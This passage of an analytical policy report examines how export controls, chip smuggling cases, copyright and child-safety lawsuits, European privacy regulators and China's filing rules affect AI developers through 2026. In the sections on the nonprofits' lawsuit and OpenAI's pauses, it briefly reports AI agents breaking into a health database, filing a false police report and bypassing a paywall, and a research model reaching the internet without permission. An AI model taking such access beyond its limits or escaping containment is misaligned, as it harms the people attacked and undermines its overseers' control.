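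The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes into China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This exemption could matter because some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). However, the rule does require sellers and data centres to investigate whether customers are Chinese-owned.

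The rule may already have changed business plans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the announcement. No authority had punished anyone under the new rule, and the February deadline was still more than two months away, so this fits the early response that the steering view predicts. But a delayed contract may go ahead once a licence is granted, and the companies changing their plans include those that rent out computing power as well as developers.

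### Smuggling

Federal prosecutors have described how restricted chips reach China anyway. A front company buys them in the United States, false paperwork names a permitted buyer, and a broker forwards them through Southeast Asia.

| Case | Chips or servers | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Florida | 400 A100s exported, and 50 H200s that agents stopped | Four people charged |
| Houston, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or attempted | One man and his company pleaded guilty, and two others face charges |
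| Servers from a US manufacturer | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million went to China | A broker pleaded guilty, and another defendant denies the charges |
| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | The owner faces three charges |

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts about $974 million and eleven defendants across these four cases. That tally omits three people described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to send through Thailand.

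The Houston case best shows the quantities involved. The smugglers' company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, or about $23,000 a chip (Click2Houston, *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*, 2025). Workers for one defendant allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash (Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

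The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. Its co-founder Wally Liaw and two others allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers and send them on to China in unmarked boxes. The $510 million figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025, so the total could be much larger. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

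The penalties are more frightening than those in the AI Act or SB 53, because conspiring to violate the export-control statute carries up to 20 years in prison. But detection can be slow. Prosecutors did not charge EarthMade's owner until September 2026 for servers he allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

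Prosecutors have probably pursued only a small part of the smuggling. SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. At the Houston price, the $974 million in Dennis's four cases would have bought about 42,000 chips, or 4% of the million. Both figures are rough, and some of the million may have entered China by means other than smuggling, but only a very large error would make the prosecuted share large.

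Smuggling is evidence that some chips get past the controls, but also that the controls restrict what Chinese customers can buy. Smugglers would have little reason to risk prison for chips that those customers could order from Nvidia.

### Whose rule keeps the H200 out?

By late 2026 both the American and Chinese governments were keeping chips from Chinese developers. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but Beijing withheld approval for larger imports because it wanted China to depend less on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

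Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. Licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its data-centre business. Because 600,000 H200s would cost far more than $2.4 billion, most of the chips in Hong Kong must have come from earlier or other sales if the Reuters figure is right.

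A Chinese developer short of H200s in December 2026 is therefore constrained partly by American law and partly by Chinese law, so attributing the whole shortage to American controls would overstate their effect. American policy may also have contributed to the shortage indirectly, since losing access to chips several times gave China a good reason to build its own, but China wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls existed.

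The United States also restricts that industry. The December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers equipment for making advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. BIS has also put Chinese chip designers on its list of restricted companies, so foreign factories need a licence to manufacture for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low estimate, because it would make the controls look effective.

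### Fewer chips, slower progress and safer development

There is good evidence that export controls leave their targets with fewer chips, suggestive evidence that they slow AI progress, and almost no evidence that they make AI development safer. People often argue about the controls as if these three outcomes were the same.

Chinese developers seem to have fewer chips than they would without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Those figures came from a sample covering only 10% to 20% of the total, and American companies had more money to spend, so they would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls.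 But the smuggling, the rented data centres and the redesigned chips all suggest that buyers wanted more than they could legally import.

It is harder to establish whether having fewer chips has slowed progress. In a December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than leading proprietary models because it had been trained with less computing. This is fairly good evidence that a shortage of computing affected a model, since the company was explaining a weakness to other researchers. It doesn't show how much of the shortage export controls caused.

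By a rough calculation, a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's current model about eleven months later if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so the controls could plausibly explain much of the gap, but so could differences in money, staff and data. The calculation also assumes that computing power and better algorithms are interchangeable and that Chinese developers improve their algorithms as fast as American ones do.

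Even a lead of a few months may matter. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks that take people about three times as long. Efficiency gains do not necessarily close the gap, because the developer with more chips can use the same improvements. DeepSeek published its methods for training V3 on H800s, so American developers could use them on better hardware.

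The claim that export controls make development safer has the weakest support. The controls don't require anyone to test a model, contain it or report an accident. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the danger that China could use advanced AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. Keeping chips from a rival's military might make the United States more secure, but it would not make a Chinese or American model less likely to escape from a test.

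Supporters can argue that slowing Chinese developers gives American ones time to be careful, but this works only if the American developers spend that time on safety. They also race one another, and controls on China don't slow OpenAI if it is worried about Google. A Chinese developer with few chips might even cut back on safety testing to free up computing for a better model. The effect on safety therefore depends on how companies respond to the advantage or shortage the controls create, though none of this shows that the controls make AI more dangerous.

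### Structural constraint or policy choice?

A structural constraint has to last, and there is a fairly strong case that these controls do. They have been in place for four years and survived a change of president, and no administration in that time has offered Chinese developers unrestricted access to the best chips. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" but that the long-term trend is clear. Chinese developers planning their next models can reasonably assume they won't get the best chips, and have to choose their suppliers, training methods and data centres accordingly. Even if the US abandoned the controls, investments in domestic chips would continue to shape what Chinese companies build.

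The opposing view is that an administration can change any part of the controls when it likes. US law exempts these rules from public notice and comment, so BIS could put the January 2026 rule into effect on the day of publication. This largely avoids the pacing problem, but it also lets an administration remove controls as quickly as it imposes them. The administration stopped sales of the H20 and within three months agreed to resume them. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in November it suspended the change for a year (Federal Register, 2025). TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* notes that President Trump authorised sales of Nvidia chips to China even as prosecutors announced the Houston smuggling case.

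Companies and events also influence the timing. The January rule followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had resigned days before. That would make the rule reactive, although Morrison Foerster says people in the industry had expected some of its provisions. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). A decision made at that level can become part of a trade negotiation with China.

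Both answers are partly right. The licence requirement for the most powerful chips has been stable enough to count as a structural constraint on Chinese developers, but access to the next tier down, such as the H20 or H200, is a policy choice that has changed several times. Unpredictable access can still influence developers, because a company that might lose its supply in three months has a reason to design its software for Huawei's chips now. For American frontier developers, the same controls remove a few customers and some competition but don't limit what they can build.

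## Do lawsuits change development or only add to its cost?

Export controls restrict a developer before it trains a model. A lawsuit usually comes after the developer has copied books or released a chatbot, and the company can often pay to settle it. If settling costs less than changing its practices, the law has only made AI development more expensive.

### Damages, settlements and injunctions

Damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay for harm it has caused. They don't forbid the conduct, so under Becker's condition a company will continue if it gains more than it expects to pay. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually in return for money. The defendant may also promise to change its behavior, but nobody can force it to agree to that. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it is the only one of the three that can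 directly stop an activity the company wants to continue. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and can face fines that grow every day.

American judges grant injunctions sparingly. A plaintiff generally has to show that it faces harm money cannot repair and that the order would not do more damage than it prevents. When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, Anthropic agreed to keep the filters it had already installed on Claude's output, which settled that part of the publishers' request, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The agreement made the filters harder to remove. The publishers also wanted an order limiting the use of lyrics in training, but the court refused, so the suit left training unchanged.

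### The copyright rulings

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training a model on books is fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because Claude learned from them to write something different. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million copies downloaded from pirate sites, and he let that claim proceed towards trial.

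Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on narrower grounds, finding that the thirteen authors who had sued it had too little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup's reasoning gives developers a reason to buy the books they train on, but under Chhabria's, buying them may not be enough.

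Anthropic settled the piracy claim before trial. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful copying. Soni, in *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors*, reports that damages could have reached $1 trillion, or roughly $150,000 for each of seven million copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). There were far fewer works than copies, partly because many copies were duplicates or had no registered copyright. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

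Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain a model. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, the authors had originally asked for an injunction as well as damages. The settlement, however, neither limited nor licensed Anthropic's future training.

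The settlement was large for Anthropic but not crippling. In September 2025, the month it submitted the settlement for approval, Anthropic announced it had raised $13 billion from investors, and its revenue was about $5 billion a year. The settlement cost about 12% of the new money, or less than four months' revenue. By November 2026 Anthropic was planning to sell up to $64.35 billion of shares to the public, more than forty times the settlement.

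The settlement looks more like a deterrent when compared with the price of books. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, 500,000 of them would cost $10 million, and Anthropic paid 150 times that. A developer now has a strong financial reason to buy books rather than take them from a pirate library, but much less reason to stop training on them.

The settlement also did not end the claims against Anthropic. More than 100 authors who had opted out sued the company in 2026 over nearly 500 works, according to Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*. They want an injunction and up to $150,000 a work, or about $75 million in total. They also sued two of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, which could affect managers more than another company expense would. In August, music publishers sued too, alleging in Sony Music Publishing et al.'s *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*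 (2026) that Anthropic had copied thousands of songs to train Claude.

### ROSS Intelligence

The start-up ROSS Intelligence trained its legal search tool partly on headnotes from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors attach to court rulings. In February 2025 a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them, the ABA Journal reported. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the use was not fair because ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and hoped to compete with it directly.

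The ruling does not bind courts in California. The judges stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, though copyright lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in generative-AI cases very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises how the court applied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

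The suit had its main effect on ROSS long before the ruling. ROSS, a small developer, closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued, because it could not raise money while paying to fight the case. No court had ordered it to stop. By contrast, a $1.5 billion payment did not noticeably slow a large developer. Litigation may therefore affect which companies survive to build AI more than what the survivors build.

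### How developers changed their data

The best evidence that copyright law changed a frontier developer's plans comes from Alsup's ruling. He found that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. Anthropic then spent millions of dollars on printed books, many second-hand, and cut off the bindings to scan the pages.

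This record comes close to supporting the steering view. Anthropic's own documents cite the law as a reason for the change, which came before any court had ruled on training. But music publishers had already sued the company in October 2023, so it had some warning. It also kept the pirated files. It continued to train on books, so the law changed the source and cost of the data but probably had little effect on what the model could do.

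Meta behaved differently under the same legal risk. In 2023 its managers discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but they abandoned the effort and downloaded copies from pirate libraries. Both companies knew that someone might sue, so expected liability evidently does not by itself determine what a company does.

Licensing deals are harder to interpret. OpenAI signed one with the Associated Press in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued OpenAI, and has since signed with many other publishers. A licence protects OpenAI from a suit, but it can also supply fresh news and archives that are hard to collect from the open web. OpenAI might have paid for some of that material even if it had faced no legal risk.

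A settlement can change the model itself when the plaintiff controls material the developer needs. In November 2025 the music generator Suno settled with Warner Music, agreeing to build new models on licensed music and retire its existing ones. Suno is not a frontier developer, and a few record companies own much of the music it would want. Writers of half a million books have far less bargaining power over a company that can buy used copies.

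### Deaths of young users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Both companies changed their products soon afterward, but legislators and regulators were also pressuring them.

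| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on 26 August, the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls on 29 September |
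| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and on 28 October senators propose banning them for minors | On 29 October Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

OpenAI's parental controls came 34 days after the Raines sued, which makes the suit a plausible cause. Legislative pressure seems a likelier cause of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, which came a year after Garcia's suit but one day after the Senate proposal, although other families had sued in September. Developers also respond to user complaints. In April 2025, four months before the Raines' suit, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that users found excessively flattering.

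Most of these changes affect who may use a chatbot and what it will discuss. Character.AI went further by building a separate model for teenagers. None of the changes made a developer's most capable model less capable.

The private suits have produced little law. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the companies were liable. By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits and one from British Columbia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

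Besides money, the eight states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, and some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). But Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it may be no safer. A week earlier, the watchdog group Common Sense Media had found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended.

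Meta's settlement with nearly every state suggests what the states suing OpenAI could win. In August 2026, Meta ended a trial by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the settlement at $16.7 billion and raises bankruptcy as a risk for OpenAI. Bankruptcy would not necessarily stop development, because a buyer could take over OpenAI's models and chips.

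Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI says it also wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". A defendant that must accept expensive safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost. A lawsuit can therefore lead to general rules because the defendant lobbies for them.

### Asking a court to halt frontier development

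On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best when the suit was filed, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from researching more capable ones without human direction. Granting both requests would constrain frontier developers more than any AI statute now in force in the United States.

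The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, as does the state attorney general's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later over the Hugging Face break-in. The nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

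Much of their evidence comes from the 2026 break-ins and the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that gained access to an Australian health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

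The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. Private parties can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement.

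Persuading a judge that building a more capable model is itself unlawful will be harder than winning an order to contain agents better. Past break-ins are good evidence for such an order, but weaker evidence that every more capable model would be a nuisance. California's legislature has also considered the dangers of frontier AI and chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure and incident reports instead of banning development. The companies can argue that a judge should not impose a stricter rule than legislators did.

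An injunction would also be difficult to supervise. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at writing, someone would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. A judge would have to consider how much safer the public would be if developers outside the case could carry on. Judging by its title, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* reports that some attorneys are skeptical of such suits. A decision on the merits of the nonprofits' requests could take years.

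In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a narrower request, for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face break-in among other incidents. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models when the request became public, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). The request therefore cannot have caused the pause, though Florida had first sued in June.

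Developers can also be sued for slowing down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a competition-law suit filed in September, alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers. Competition law forbids some agreements between rivals but does not stop a company from pausing on its own. If the suit succeeds, it could discourage joint slowdowns that would protect a cautious developer from losing customers.

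### Whether liability is reactive by nature

Supporters of the reactive view can point out that a court usually needs a plaintiff who has been injured, which can happen only after the product exists. Defenders of the common law, among others, reply that a legal payout over one product influences how that company and others design their next ones.

The reply is convincing when harms are common and a developer can estimate their cost. Anthropic's settlement gave the whole industry a rough price for using pirated books. Further settlements over teenagers' deaths could set a rough price for offering chatbots without age limits. The best confirmation would be product changes at companies that nobody has sued, because a defendant may change its product only to look better in court.

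Expected liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $500 million. If money were its only motive, it would spend at most a tenth of what the risk justifies on preventing the disaster.

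Insurance can turn a distant liability into an immediate cost, since an insurer may charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it until it improves. But Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the nonprofits quote that warning in their complaint. The warning is a good reason to doubt that the prospect of paying damages would make any developer careful enough about the largest risks, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has broken the law.

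## When a developer holds back, is law the reason?

Developers have sometimes held back by withdrawing a chatbot from a country, keeping a finished model from the public or stopping training for days or weeks. The reason may be law, but it may also be a technical failure, a weak product or the company's own safety policy.

These causes are easier to separate if we know whether the change came before or after legal pressure and whether it applied worldwide. A delay in only one jurisdiction is probably related to law, but a worldwide delay might be too, because of the Brussels effect. What the company held back also matters, because withholding a finished model from some users is a smaller change than not training it.

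### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there without processing that data, so it took the service offline in Italy.

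The Garante soon set out its terms for lifting the order, according to its *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how the service used personal data and to ask users their age. It also had to let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as grounds for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights.

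ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, added a way to have inaccurate information erased, and given all European users a form to keep their chats out of training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe. Some of the new information also reached users outside Europe, according to a Garante statement in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

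Law is clearly the main reason OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy and changed the service. ChatGPT disappeared only in Italy, just after an order from the Garante, the country's privacy regulator, and the changes closely match the Garante's list of requirements. OpenAI gave the same explanation, telling ABC News that the Garante had ordered it to stop offering ChatGPT in Italy (*Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

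The changes were modest, though. The age check accepted whatever age a user typed in, and OpenAI still had to build a real verification system. The opt-out form affected the data for later models, but the Garante did not make OpenAI retrain its existing model.

### A fine that did not survive

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal basis, had told users too little, had not reported the breach to the Garante and had no system for verifying ages. OpenAI had also failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*.

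The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) recounts that OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's emergency order, but the Irish regulator did not formally recognise it until 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case for a fine twenty days before that recognition.

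The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by February 2024. The judge disagreed, holding that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before deciding which authority was in charge.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish the conduct. Ireland's authority comes from the Irish establishment, which the regulator had not recognised when ChatGPT launched. The article applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, about a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. If it gained one a month before the first fine, all of those cases could collapse. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

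The emergency order in the Italian case changed the product within a month. The fine came nineteen months after the order and no longer stands, so a count of surviving fines would leave the case out. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the decision the only final one in Europe about generative AI's launch period, but says regulators changed several products without a fine.

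### Meta's training pause and late launch

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It sent Europeans more than two billion notifications about the plan. Training was due to start in June, but on 14 June Meta announced a delay.

Accounts differ on whose decision this was. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported an order. Meta's post *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) described a request from the Irish regulator on behalf of its European counterparts. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), that regulator, the Data Protection Commission, welcomed "the decision by Meta", which it said followed "intensive engagement". Few cases show so clearly what a company would otherwise have done, because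 Meta had a plan and a date, and it dropped the date after regulators raised concerns.

The pause lasted more than eleven months. Meanwhile, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Europe's data-protection authorities for a joint opinion on training AI with personal data, which they issued in December 2024. Meta then revised its plan and began training on 27 May 2025. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave people longer notice and an easier form for objecting, removed identifying details from data, and added filters to the training data and the model's output. The pause and these changes affected training itself, although only one source of data.

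The late launch of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, is harder to attribute to law. It appeared in the United States in 2023 but in Europe only in March 2025. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system". Fratta had written in June 2024 that Meta could not launch the chatbot in Europe because, without European data, it would be "a second-rate experience". But the version Meta launched there in March 2025 handled only text and had not been trained on EU users' data, as The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* reports. Meta would not start training on European posts for another two months. Regulators had therefore made the product worse, in Meta's view, but Meta could still launch it and decided how long to wait.

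In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, from the EU. It planned to release them in the United Kingdom, whose data-protection law is nearly identical, so the text of the law cannot explain the difference. Meta's explanation was that EU regulators took much longer to interpret the law. That is plausible, although British regulators also had questions about the training plan, according to Fratta. But Meta was also arguing publicly for looser rules, and withholding a product is a good way to make that argument.

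The Irish regulator used more force against X in August 2024, when it asked the country's High Court to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month without a fine.

### China's filing system

In China, a developer has legal duties before its chatbot reaches the public. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* dates China's generative-AI measures to 15 August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration. It must also file its algorithm with the central administration. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A provider whose app runs on another company's filed model only has to register the app locally.

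The system is older than ChatGPT. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to March 2022, when China began requiring filings and security assessments for recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion.

The measures appear to have delayed releases. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Several rivals opened theirs the same day. Unfinished work could explain one company's five-month delay, but it is unlikely to explain why several companies released their chatbots on the same day.

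The number of filed services has since grown quickly. It rose from 346 at the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), to 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers the notice for January and February, when another 48 services brought the total to 796, alongside 481 registered apps. Digital Policy Alert also describes the next notice, which added 72 services and 49 apps, for totals of 868 and 530.

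The notices list only completed filings, so those totals show that officials let many services through, but not how many they refused, how many providers gave up halfway, or how long each service waited. Public penalties don't show this either. In April 2026 regulators punished three platforms with measures such as warnings and orders to correct their conduct, but China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) attributes the penalties to missing labels on AI-generated content, not to missing registrations.

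The system mainly controls release, since a company can train a model before it files. But the assessment gives developers a reason to prepare during training. In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee advised them not to use a source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful content, which in China includes some political speech. The law acts in advance here, though much of its effect is on which topics a chatbot will discuss.

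### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. Axios reported the pause on 18 August, along with the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

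No authority is known to have ordered either pause, but several were putting pressure on OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers sixteen days before the first pause was reported, but sent its first formal requests for information only afterwards. Nine days before the second pause, a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to recall models. California's attorney general served a subpoena at the end of September, after training had stopped.

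The containment failure best explains the September pause. The pause began after a specific accident and applied everywhere, and OpenAI had good reasons to stop even without a regulator, since a model that can unexpectedly reach the internet might attack OpenAI's customers or OpenAI itself. Law may still have made the decision easier, because another break-in while several authorities were asking questions would have been very damaging. A memo from 19 or 20 September that discussed the Commission or Florida would help show how much law mattered.

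The second pause was also short. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, losing eleven days of progress means forgoing about 7% growth in those horizons. A company can accept a delay that short more easily than one of several months, with or without a law.

### Anthropic restricts a model and drops a promise

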